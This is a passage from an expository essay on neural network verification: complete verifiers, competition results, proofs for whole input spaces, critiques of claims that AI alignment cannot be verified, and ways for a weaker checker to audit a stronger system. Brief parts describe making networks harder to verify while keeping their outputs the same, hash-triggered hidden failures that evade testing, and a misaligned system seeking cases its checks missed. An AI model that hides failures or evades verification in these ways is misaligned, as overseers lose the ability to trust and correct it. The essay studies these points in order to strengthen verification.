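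State space models don't fit the unary description so well either. A longer text takes them more time but no more memory, so the hardware gives no reason to choose a particular length limit. The natural problem is to verify them with a fixed bit width and no length limit, which is PSPACE-complete for diagonal models. Both papers on graph networks treat the bit width as unary, because a computer has to store every bit of each number.

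A guarantee that an agent will *never* do something, however long it runs, goes beyond any unary limit on the number of steps. The difficulty of verifying it then depends on how much the agent can store. A one-terabyte disk for saving notes adds 8 × 10^12 bits to the agent's state. The number of possible states is enormous but finite, and the problem is in PSPACE if we count every bit of storage toward the input size. It can become undecidable only if the agent can always get more storage.

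## What do worst-case theorems say about one trained network?

A completeness theorem concerns an infinite family of networks, so it gives no running time for verifying any particular one. It holds even if most networks in the family are easy to verify. Existing verifiers settle most questions about small trained networks within minutes, but nearly all of those questions cover only a tiny part of the input space. Researchers have also checked whole input spaces when the network had few possible inputs or a structure they could explain.

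For one network and one property, the answer is either yes or no, so one of two trivial programs, "print yes" or "print no", gives the right answer immediately. Complexity classes don't measure how hard it is to find out which program is right in a single case. Similarly, generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete, but this sets no lower limit on the time needed to solve ordinary chess, which is one finite game.

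Bournez and colleagues point out that the theorems and the practical tools deal with the same reachability problem. But hardness proofs build their networks from logical formulas, whereas training adjusts weights to fit data. The theorems in the earlier sections don't show whether training tends to produce networks that are hard or easy to verify, so we have to look at results from running verifiers on trained networks.

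### How a verifier avoids trying every activation pattern

A complete verifier always reaches a definite answer if it has enough time. Most of them use a method called branch and bound:

1. Work out the range of values that can enter each ReLU.
2. If the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the ReLU never switches. It is stable, and a linear function can replace it. The other ReLUs are unstable.
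3. Use the ranges to bound the output. If the bound is good enough to prove the property, stop.
4. Otherwise, pick an unstable ReLU, treat "active" and "inactive" as separate cases, and repeat the process for each.

Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, both between 0 and 1, and its output is the sum of four ReLUs. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 3.2.

| ReLU | Value before the ReLU | Range | Status |
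|---|---|---|---|
| A | x + y - 1 | -1 to 1 | Unstable |
| B | x - y | -1 to 1 | Unstable |
| C | x + 1 | 1 to 2 | Always active |
| D | y - 2 | -2 to -1 | Always inactive |

The simplest bound adds the highest possible values, 1 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 4. This is too high because A and B cannot both be 1. A is 1 only when x and y are both 1, and then B is 0.

We get a better bound by keeping track of x and y. Between the two ends of its range, a ReLU lies on or below the straight line that joins its values at those ends. This gives A ≤ (x + y)/2 and B ≤ (x - y + 1)/2. Adding C = x + 1 gives a total of at most 2x + 3/2, which is never more than 3.5. That is still too high, so we have to branch:

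| Case | Upper bound on the output | Highest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A inactive | (3x - y + 3)/2 | 3 | Proved |
| A active | (5x + y + 1)/2 | 3.5 | Split on B |
| A active, B active | 3x | 3 | Proved |
| A active, B inactive | 2x + y | 3 | Proved |

The property therefore holds for all infinitely many inputs. Four ReLUs have 16 possible activation patterns, but two of the ReLUs were stable, which left four patterns. We covered these with three final cases, because the first case didn't need a second split.

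A smaller box of inputs is easier to check. If x is between 0.8 and 0.9 and y is between 0.3 and 0.4, A and B are always active too, so the check needs no branching. The output is then exactly 3x, which is at most 2.7.

Real verifiers add many refinements. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of its bounding lines to make the bounds as tight as possible. It can also process hundreds of thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

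### What the cost depends on

With k unstable ReLUs, there are at most 2^k cases. The number of inputs affects how long each case takes, but not this limit. A network with 150,000 inputs and 20 unstable ReLUs has at most about a million cases, while one with 5 inputs and 300 unstable ReLUs could have far more. When there are few inputs, verifiers often split the input ranges instead of the ReLUs, and the number of inputs then matters more.

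We can make a network harder to verify without changing what it computes. In the example above, C always equals x + 1, so we could replace it with max(0, x - 1/2) - max(0, 1/2 - x) + 3/2, which is equal to it but contains two unstable ReLUs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe test problems based on this idea in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A program called ReluSplitter makes a network's stable neurons unstable, producing an equivalent network for which the same property is harder to prove. The best two tools still solved all 120 of these problems, but another tool, NNV, solved only 57.

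The difficulty of verifying a network therefore depends on both the function it computes and how its weights represent that function, so a developer could make a network hard to verify without changing its outputs.

The competition included networks of the kind used in the NP-completeness proof. One of its organisers generated 100 random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable, then turned each into a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Four tools solved all 100, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. Trying every setting of 100 variables would take about 10^30 forward passes. This result doesn't conflict with the theorem, because random formulas of this size are easy for modern satisfiability programs. It shows that a network of the kind used in a hardness proof can still be easy to verify.

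### Results from the verification competition

VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool scores points for a proof or a valid counterexample and loses 15 times as many for a wrong answer. The time limits for one set of problems usually total at most six hours, and most tools in 2026 ran on a single GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory.

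In 2026, α,β-CROWN came first in the main track, solving 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It also solved all 245 problems in a second track. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems in the main track. Its developers had built it in two months with the coding tool Claude Code. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN also won the year before, among seven tools compared on 25 sets of problems.

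| Type of network | Weights | Inputs | Time limit per problem | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft networks | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
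| Binarized traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 480 seconds | 36 of 45 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

Neither the number of weights nor the number of inputs predicts the share of problems solved. The largest network, VGG-16, has about 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all of its problems, partly because some of them let only one pixel change. For the traffic sign networks, all 36 solved problems were solved by finding a counterexample rather than by proving the property.

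The percentages also depend on who chose the problems and how. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the problems for the CIFAR-100 networks and the vision transformers, and left out properties that a simple bound could prove. Another set of problems comes from a larger experiment without this filter. Its designer took six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness properties for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 (5%) timed out, with rates from 1.3% to 14.3% depending on the network.

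Training for verifiability reduces accuracy. The two CIFAR-10 networks trained to withstand the larger pixel changes classified only about 57% of unaltered test images correctly.

A deliberately simple entry, SuperSimple, shows how much branching helps. It searches for counterexamples by following the network's gradient, then tries to prove the property using bounds alone, without branching. It solved 1,551 problems in the main track, but only 544 by proof, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. On a set of networks with planted counterexamples that gradient searches rarely find, α,β-CROWN found 45 and SuperSimple found none.

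Some of the reported proofs may be wrong, because a claimed proof counts under the competition's rules unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. ACT, one of the tools, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, far more than any other tool. It also gave 10 wrong answers elsewhere in the competition, so I am cautious about its perfect score.

All of these networks are small by current standards. A model with a trillion weights is about 7,000 times the size of VGG-16. For the sentence classifiers, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only the small network that classifies those numbers. Even then, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 662 of the 1,080 properties.

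Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* tested two ways of spreading the work over two GPUs. The first divides both the weights and the calculations. For a network with one layer of 262,144 neurons, this cut peak memory on each GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes, but in deeper networks the bounds became much looser, in one case by almost 800. The second method divides only the stored weights and assembles each layer when needed. It gave exactly the same bounds as a single GPU and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks.

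Neither method reduces the number of cases. In the worst case, a thousand processors that split the cases perfectly could handle only about ten more unstable ReLUs than one processor could in the same time.

### Small boxes and whole input spaces

In a typical robustness problem, the inputs form a small box around one image. For the vision transformers, each of the 3,072 colour values may change by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, so the box contains up to 3^3,072 digital images, or about 10^1,466. Nobody could try them all, but α,β-CROWN often proved a property for every image in a box in under 100 seconds.

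But there are about 10^7,398 possible images of this size, so the box contains only about one in 10^5,932 of them, and covering the whole space with such boxes is infeasible. Robustness also can't hold everywhere unless the network always gives the same answer, because a tiny change to the input must change the answer wherever two classes meet.

Properties that can hold for every input are usually different, such as the aircraft network never outputting "clear of conflict" in a dangerous position. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of problems called Cersyve, which covers a controller's entire bounded state space. Each network combines a controller, a model of its surroundings and a proposed set of safe states. The verifier must show that the proposed set is an invariant and that every state in it satisfies the safety rules.

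Three tools solved all 12 Cersyve problems, proving six and refuting six, within time limits averaging about 90 seconds. These networks have only two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 weights. Five tools also solved all 32 problems about two-level lattice networks, which have two inputs, each ranging from -2 to 2. The largest of these networks has 67 million weights. With so few inputs, a tool can feasibly cover a large region by splitting it into smaller ones.

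### Running the network on every input

The simplest way to verify a whole input space is to run the network on every input. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, did this for networks like those in ACAS Xu by rounding the inputs first.

The original aircraft system was a table of scores for each possible action, which took up about two gigabytes. Its developers trained 45 networks to imitate the table in 2.4 megabytes. Since the table contains only certain values of each measurement, Jia and Rinard round every measurement to the nearest of these before passing it to the network:

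| Measurement | Number of values |
|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft | 32 |
| Direction of the other aircraft | 41 |
| Heading of the other aircraft | 41 |
| Speed of own aircraft | 4 |
| Speed of the other aircraft | 4 |

Multiplying these gives 860,672 possible inputs, which can be encoded in about 20 bits instead of the 160 bits in five 32-bit numbers. Running a network on all of them on one processor core took 0.384 seconds with five hidden layers of 50 neurons and 0.866 seconds with seven hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. There are 35 such combinations, so checking a full set of the larger networks would take about half a minute at the same speed.

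For one property, Jia and Rinard compared this method with ReluVal, a verifier that analyses the network's internal calculations. ReluVal took 0.622 seconds on the small network and 171 seconds on the large one. Only 60 of the rounded inputs were relevant to the property, and checking them took 0.002 seconds on either network. Enumeration also avoids the problem of rounding errors, because it can run the same program that the aircraft will use.

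The result applies to the network together with its rounding step. Without that step, the network could still fail on inputs between the 860,672 points. Jia and Rinard had to train their own networks because the developers of the original ones could not release the training data. The larger network chose the same action as the table for 98.5% of its entries.

Even a network that passes every such test may not prevent collisions, because collisions depend on a sequence of decisions. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, used rounding to study the original networks together with the movement of the aircraft. They started from all near collisions, defined as states in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same altitude, and worked backwards one second at a time. At each step, they ran the networks on every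 rounded state that could have come before and kept those in which the network would have given the necessary command. If this process reaches a state in which the aircraft are still outside the system's range of 60,760 feet, the system can allow a collision. If it runs out of earlier states, the rounded system is safe.

Bak and Tran could not prove that the system was safe, even when they assumed perfect sensors, immediate responses and another aircraft that flies straight ahead at constant speed. With finer rounding, they found collisions that also occurred in the original, unrounded system. When they further restricted the speed of the aircraft using the system, they could prove that the rounded system was safe.

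### Shorter proofs for networks that we understand

Checking every input becomes impractical as inputs get longer, but an explanation of how a network works can replace much of that checking. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on 151 small transformers they had trained to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They could also run each model on all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. On average, the models gave the right answer on 99.92% of them.

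Gross and colleagues first worked out how the models find the largest number. The attention mechanism gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, so the largest number usually dominates. The model then copies the number that gets the most attention.

They used this structure to reduce the number of inputs to check. Take the input 9, 40, 5, 12. The largest number is 40, and the last is 12, where the model makes its prediction. Attention takes a weighted average, so the model's scores for this input are roughly a blend of its scores for simpler inputs. If the model is right on every input made up of 40, 12 and 9, and on every input made up of 40, 12 and 5, with 12 always last, it must also be right on this one. So they only had to check inputs with at most three different numbers. They reduced the work much further by reusing intermediate results and assuming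 the worst possible order.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2^47 (1.4 × 10^14) | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Simplify the model's calculations as well | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, but guarantees a slightly lower accuracy. The difference in operations grows with the length of the input, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with length, while the number of operations in the second proof grows only with the square of the length. For inputs of ten numbers instead of four, the formulas from Gross and colleagues imply about 2 × 10^25 operations for the first proof and about 200 million for the second.

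These proofs give a minimum accuracy, which is a weaker guarantee than showing that every input passes. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof methods. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy, and the shortest guaranteed a much lower one, because they replaced parts of the model with simpler approximations. A proof has to assume that the resulting errors combine in the worst possible way. In practice the errors mostly cancel out, but nobody had a short explanation of why. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the model's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless.

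They expect this problem in larger networks too, where errors can build up over many layers. Their models had one layer and no ReLUs, and performed a very simple task. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two later studies that use the same approach, one by Wu and colleagues and one by Jaburi and colleagues. It describes the approach as a way to test any explanation of how a model works. A more accurate explanation should allow a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee.

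Verifiers can also help find such explanations. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use verifiers to look for a small part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. Their methods can prove that this part agrees with the whole network throughout a continuous region of inputs, whereas earlier methods relied on approximations. We could then study the smaller part instead of the whole network for inputs in that region.

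### Why programs are easier to prove correct

No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is correct, so in the worst case program verification is harder than any coNP problem, yet people do prove properties of real programs. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. One of these proofs shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size. Earlier proofs of this kind took years of expert work, including 20 person-years for the seL4 operating system kernel.

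These proofs are possible because programmers write code they can understand. They divide a program into functions, each with a specific job, and usually have a reason to think each one works. A proof can follow the same structure. For example, once we have proved that a sorting function returns a sorted list, we can rely on that wherever the program uses the function, without looking at its code again. The length of the proof then depends more on the length of the program than on the number of possible inputs.

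Trained weights may not have this kind of structure. Training adjusts a network to produce the right outputs, but it doesn't require the network's parts to have separate functions or to perform them exactly. Gross and colleagues found a simple explanation for the transformers they studied, but they had to discover it after training because nobody had designed it. The explanation was only approximately true, and the remaining errors made the short proofs much weaker.

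We can sometimes change the system to make a proof easier. Claude fixed bugs in some of the libraries before proving them secure, and developers can train networks to be easier to verify, as they did with the image classifiers in the competition. Neither approach is guaranteed to work on a network that someone else has trained. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some networks have properties that no efficient test can detect.

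## Do published claims that AI behaviour cannot be verified follow from these theorems?

Some recent papers use hardness theorems to argue that nobody can verify that an advanced AI system is safe. The theorems mostly rule out a procedure that works for every system, and the papers' broader conclusions often don't follow. Several of the proofs also assume that a verifier can run a system but can't read its weights.

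High-stakes uses of AI might require less than one failure in a billion. One argument is that checking whether a system meets such a threshold is coNP-complete, and therefore infeasible for any complex system.

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound verifier never approves a misaligned system, meaning one that doesn't behave as intended. A complete verifier never rejects an aligned system, and a tractable one finishes in polynomial time.

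*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) relies on theorems about arbitrary programs and about finite machines of every size. It then extends the argument to systems that rewrite their own code.

| Argument | What it covers | Hardness it relies on | What the theorem rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | All n-bit inputs | coNP-completeness | A fast general procedure, if P ≠ NP |
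| Trilemma, feedforward networks | All inputs of a network | NP-completeness of reachability | A fast general procedure, if P ≠ NP |
| Trilemma, finite testing | Infinitely many inputs | A verifier sees only finitely many outputs | A general procedure that only runs the system |
| Arbitrary programs | Unlimited inputs and memory | Rice's theorem | Any general procedure, however slow |
| All finite hardware | Machines of every finite size | Trakhtenbrot's theorem | Any general procedure for all sizes at once |
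| Self-modification | Arbitrary programs and their next versions | Rice's theorem | Any general way to predict whether safety survives |

None of these theorems shows that a particular system is unsafe or impossible to verify. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) likewise concludes that they make a general verification procedure for open-ended use unlikely, but don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

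### Three questions about an error rate

The error-rate argument starts from the tautology problem. It turns a formula with n variables into a system that fails exactly on the inputs that make the formula false, so checking for perfect safety is coNP-complete.

The argument then allows a small error rate. If the formula is not a tautology, at least one of the 2^n inputs fails, so the error rate is at least 1/2^n. Requiring an error rate below 1/2^n is therefore the same as requiring no failures.

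This step covers a threshold of one in a billion only if the system has at most 29 input bits. Such a system has at most 537 million inputs, so we could test them all. As the number of input bits grows, the proof covers only smaller thresholds. For a network that classifies 784-pixel black-and-white images, it covers only thresholds below about 10^-236, which is far smaller than any practical threshold.

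The difficulty depends on which question we ask:

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does the network ever fail? | coNP-complete to rule out |
| Is the error rate at most a given threshold, exactly? | PP-complete |
| Is the error rate below one in a million or above two in a million, if either answer will do in between? | Random sampling settles it |

The exact question stays hard even for a small fixed threshold. Deciding whether a network K fails on more than half of its inputs is PP-complete. We can add 29 input bits and build a network that fails exactly when all 29 are 0 and K fails. This divides the error rate by 2^29, so the new rate is above 1/2^30, or about one in a billion, exactly when K's rate is above one half.

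The exact question is probably harder than claimed, because a single failing input doesn't refute "at most one failure in a billion". If the question were coNP-complete, PP would equal coNP, which most theorists consider very unlikely.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a network's error rate is one in a million or higher. A random input then passes with probability at most 0.999999, and N independent random inputs all pass with probability at most 0.999999^N. This bound falls to 5% when N is about 3 million. So if 3 million random inputs all pass, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a million.

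| Error rate to rule out | Failure-free tests needed | Time at 1,000 tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3,000 | 3 seconds |
| One in a million | 3 million | 50 minutes |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 35 days |
| One in a trillion | 3 trillion | 95 years |

The number of tests doesn't depend on how many possible inputs or weights the network has, although each test takes longer on a larger network. If one test fails, we need about 4.7 million tests instead of 3 million to support the same claim.

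The margin between the two error rates matters more. We can distinguish an error rate of one in a million from two in a million by running 30 million tests and counting the failures. We expect about 30 failures at the lower rate and 60 at the higher one, so a cut-off at 45 gives the wrong answer less than 3% of the time. Distinguishing 1 in a million from 1.01 in a million takes about 100 billion tests. If the margin shrinks to a single input, distinguishing the two rates becomes the PP-complete question.

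Even a low error rate can mean many failures. A system that answers a billion requests a day with an error rate just under one in a million could fail almost 1,000 times a day.

The result also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Almost all 784-pixel black-and-white images look like random noise, so a network could pass 3 million random images and still fail on every picture of a handwritten digit. If no input is more than 100 times as likely in use as it was in testing, the error rate in use is at most 100 times the rate on inputs drawn like the tests. No such limit applies if somebody is searching for inputs that fail.

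Defenders of the error-rate argument similarly reply that a capable system with the wrong goals would look for cases that the checks had missed, so its average behaviour is little reassurance. We would then need to know whether any failure exists, and the coNP-completeness result does apply to that question, though only to the worst case.

Even someone who reads a network's weights may be unable to find an input that makes it fail. For example, a network might compute a secure hash of its input, a scrambled version that nobody knows how to reverse, and fail only if the hash equals a stored number. Random tests would almost never find the failing input, and working it out from the weights would mean reversing the hash.

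The error-rate argument includes a weaker construction of this kind, a system that fails whenever a secret, random-looking function outputs 1. This happens on about half of all inputs, so twenty random tests have only about a one-in-a-million chance of finding no failures.

### Does a verifier have to rely on tests?

For feedforward networks, Agarwal's trilemma follows from coNP-completeness alone if P ≠ NP, because a sound, complete and tractable verifier would solve a coNP-complete problem in polynomial time.

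Agarwal adds a second barrier that is supposed to remain even if P = NP. A polynomial-time verifier can test only polynomially many inputs. Some aligned system and some misaligned system give the same outputs on all of those inputs, so the verifier must either approve the misaligned system or reject the aligned one.

The paper illustrates this with systems that have a single parameter θ between 0 and 1. Each system outputs 1 when its input x is greater than θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give different outputs only when x is between about 0.04 and 0.06. If all the test inputs lie outside that range, the tests can't distinguish the two systems.

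However, a verifier that can read θ can be sound, complete and fast, because it only has to compare θ with 0.05. Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, but the proof counts only the inputs the verifier tests. This is the query argument again, which limits only people who can't see the weights. If P equalled NP, a program that read the weights could verify pointwise properties of ReLU networks over all inputs in polynomial time, despite the second barrier.

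Agarwal also presents an experiment as confirming the trilemma. The network had two inputs and 32 ReLUs, and was trained to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. A fast method that passes only ranges of values from layer to layer proved that the network did this for 49% of that input region, but not for all of it.

The 32 lines along which this network's ReLUs switch divide the square into at most 529 regions, so an exact method could settle the question by solving at most 529 small linear programs. The fast method failed because its bounds were loose.

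Rice's theorem applies to Turing-complete systems, which can run any program if they have enough memory. Agarwal notes that deployed language models aren't Turing-complete in this sense because they have fixed context windows and finite precision, so only the NP-hardness result applies to them.

Agarwal also shows that any two of the three goals are compatible. Exact verifiers are sound and complete but can be slow, while methods based on bounds are sound and fast but leave some cases undecided. A program that always answers "aligned" is complete and fast, but it is unsound and useless. Agarwal recommends that anyone making a safety claim state which goal they give up and which inputs the claim covers. This is good advice whether or not the second barrier holds.

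### Does finite hardware help?

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide a property of what arbitrary programs compute, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a program counts as safe only if it always gives a safe answer. For any program M, we can build a new program that runs M and then gives a safe answer. The new program is safe exactly when M stops, so a general safety verifier could be used to decide whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

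*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) argues that we can avoid this problem by building AI only from machines that are guaranteed to halt. But guaranteed halting isn't enough if inputs can be arbitrarily long. Consider a program that takes a number t, runs a fixed machine M for t steps, and misbehaves if M has stopped by then. The program always halts, but it is safe on every input exactly when M never stops, which no algorithm can decide for every M. We therefore also need to limit the length of the inputs.

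Gumbau Mezquita replies to the halting proposal with Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure can describe a machine and a record of everything it does, so no algorithm can certify a safety property across all possible finite machines.

As Gumbau Mezquita also points out, exhaustive search can check any one fixed structure. The general problem is undecidable because the theorem sets no limit on the structure's size, just as verification becomes undecidable for a network that can run for any number of steps. A deployed system, however, runs on hardware of a known size. If we fix the property and give a size limit in unary, any counterexample is a short proof that the answer is "no", so the problem is in coNP.

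The paper argues that even a fixed structure can be infeasible to verify, because some properties have no sub-exponential verification method if P ≠ PSPACE. The sub-exponential claim doesn't follow, because P ≠ PSPACE, like P ≠ NP, would rule out only polynomial-time methods.

Gumbau Mezquita considers self-modifying systems in which a fixed rule turns each program into its next version. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its next version will have the same safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "the rule preserves safety". Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a system can have a lasting certificate only if it has stopped changing what it computes.

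This conclusion has a simple counterexample. Suppose a program is safe if its output is always 0 or more. The next version of a program compares the old version's outputs on inputs 0 and 1. If they are equal, it adds 1 to the old version's output on every input, and if they differ, it always outputs -1.

If we start with a program that always answers 0, the next version always answers 1, the one after that always answers 2, and so on. The system never stops changing, but we can prove that every version is safe, because adding 1 to a non-negative number never makes it negative. The rule still meets the theorem's conditions. For example, the program that returns its input is safe, but the rule makes it unsafe because the program gives different answers for 0 and 1.

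The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but a proof about one particular program may still be possible. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorems don't settle whether a particular system will ever fail, and calls this an empirical question. For some systems, like the one above, we can answer it with a proof.

The paper also argues that a supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, and would be just as hard to verify. But a supervisor doesn't have to work everything out for itself. A program that checks formal proofs can be much simpler than the software it helps verify, or than the person or program that found the proofs.

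### Estimating an error rate from the weights

Random sampling does not use any information about how a network works, so someone who can read the weights might do better. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, even if catastrophes are too rare to show up in tests.

In 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* gave an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is 10^-18, so we would need about 10^18 random tests to see one catastrophe. If we know from the network's structure that the events are independent, we can estimate each probability separately and multiply them. That takes only about 3 million tests. (The match with the 3 million failure-free tests above is a coincidence.)

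ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling would in the same time. The algorithm would use the explanation, but people might not be able to understand it.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for wide feedforward networks with random weights. To illustrate the idea with one neuron, suppose it computes max(0, 3x + 4y), where x and y are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sum 3x + 4y is then also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, so a standard formula gives the neuron's average output as 5/√(2π), or about 1.99, without running the neuron on any inputs.

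In later layers the values are correlated and no longer exactly normal. The algorithm therefore tracks means, covariances and higher-order statistics called cumulants, which measure how far a distribution is from normal. It updates them layer by layer through to the output. For networks with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues prove that the algorithm can match the accuracy of sampling with about n times less computation. The proof requires polynomial activation functions and a sufficiently small target error.

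They also tested ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. The best versions of the algorithm outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling.

The method did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 random tests, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million with an error of less than 30%. Most samples of 5,695 inputs would not contain such an event.

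These results don't yet apply to real models. The guarantees are for random weights and inputs with a simple known distribution. Wu and colleagues list networks with trained or deliberately chosen weights as open problems, and they expect that both cases will require information about how the weights were trained or chosen. An estimate of the average also can't rule out every failure, because a failure on one input out of 2^n changes the average by only 1/2^n.

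### Checking a count with help from an untrusted prover

The sum-check protocol can confirm an exact count over all inputs. A checker with limited computing power asks a very powerful prover for the count, then asks follow-up questions that are very likely to detect a false answer. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced the protocol around 1990.

Take the formula (a OR b) AND (b OR c), which five of the eight settings satisfy. On 0s and 1s, p OR q has the same value as p + q - pq, so we can replace the formula with

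g(a, b, c) = (a + b - ab)(b + c - bc)

This is 1 for settings that satisfy the formula and 0 for the others, but we can also evaluate it at other numbers. The prover claims that the eight values add up to 5. In each round, the prover adds up g over all settings of the later variables and sends the result as a formula in the current one. The checker tests that the formula's values at 0 and 1 add up to the current claim, then picks a random number for that variable:

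| Round | Prover's formula | Checker's test | Random choice | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 | a = 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 10 + b - 9b² | 10 + 2 = 12 | b = 2 | -24 |
| 3 | 8c - 16 | -16 - 8 = -24 | c = 5 | 24 |

Finally, the checker computes g(10, 2, 5) directly. This is (-8) × (-3) = 24, which matches the last claim.

If the prover had claimed a total of 6, the formula a + 2 would have failed the first test. The prover would have needed a false formula such as 2a + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 6. But 2a + 2 and a + 2 are equal only at a = 0, so for almost any random choice of a, the prover would have to defend another false claim.

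Each additional variable gives the prover another chance to get a false count accepted, but the overall probability remains small. With 784 variables, formulas of degree up to 1,000 and random numbers drawn from 10^18 possible values, a false count is accepted less than once in a trillion attempts. In practice, the calculations use remainders after division by a large prime, which keeps the numbers short.

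To apply this to a network, we give every gate in its checking circuit its own variable. This doesn't change the count, because each input determines the values of all the gates. If the checker confirms that zero inputs fail, the network passes on every input, except for a tiny chance that the confirmation is wrong. The checker needs only polynomial time, but it must read the weights for the final calculation. The protocol can also determine whether the exact error rate is below a threshold, with the same tiny chance of error.

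Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem in PSPACE, which includes verifying a controller with a fixed amount of memory over runs of any length. In these finite settings, a supervisor can therefore check the work of a far more powerful system without being able to do that work.

The prover still has to add up exponentially many values. The 784-pixel network has about 10^236 possible inputs, so nobody could act as the prover unless the network's structure offered a shortcut.
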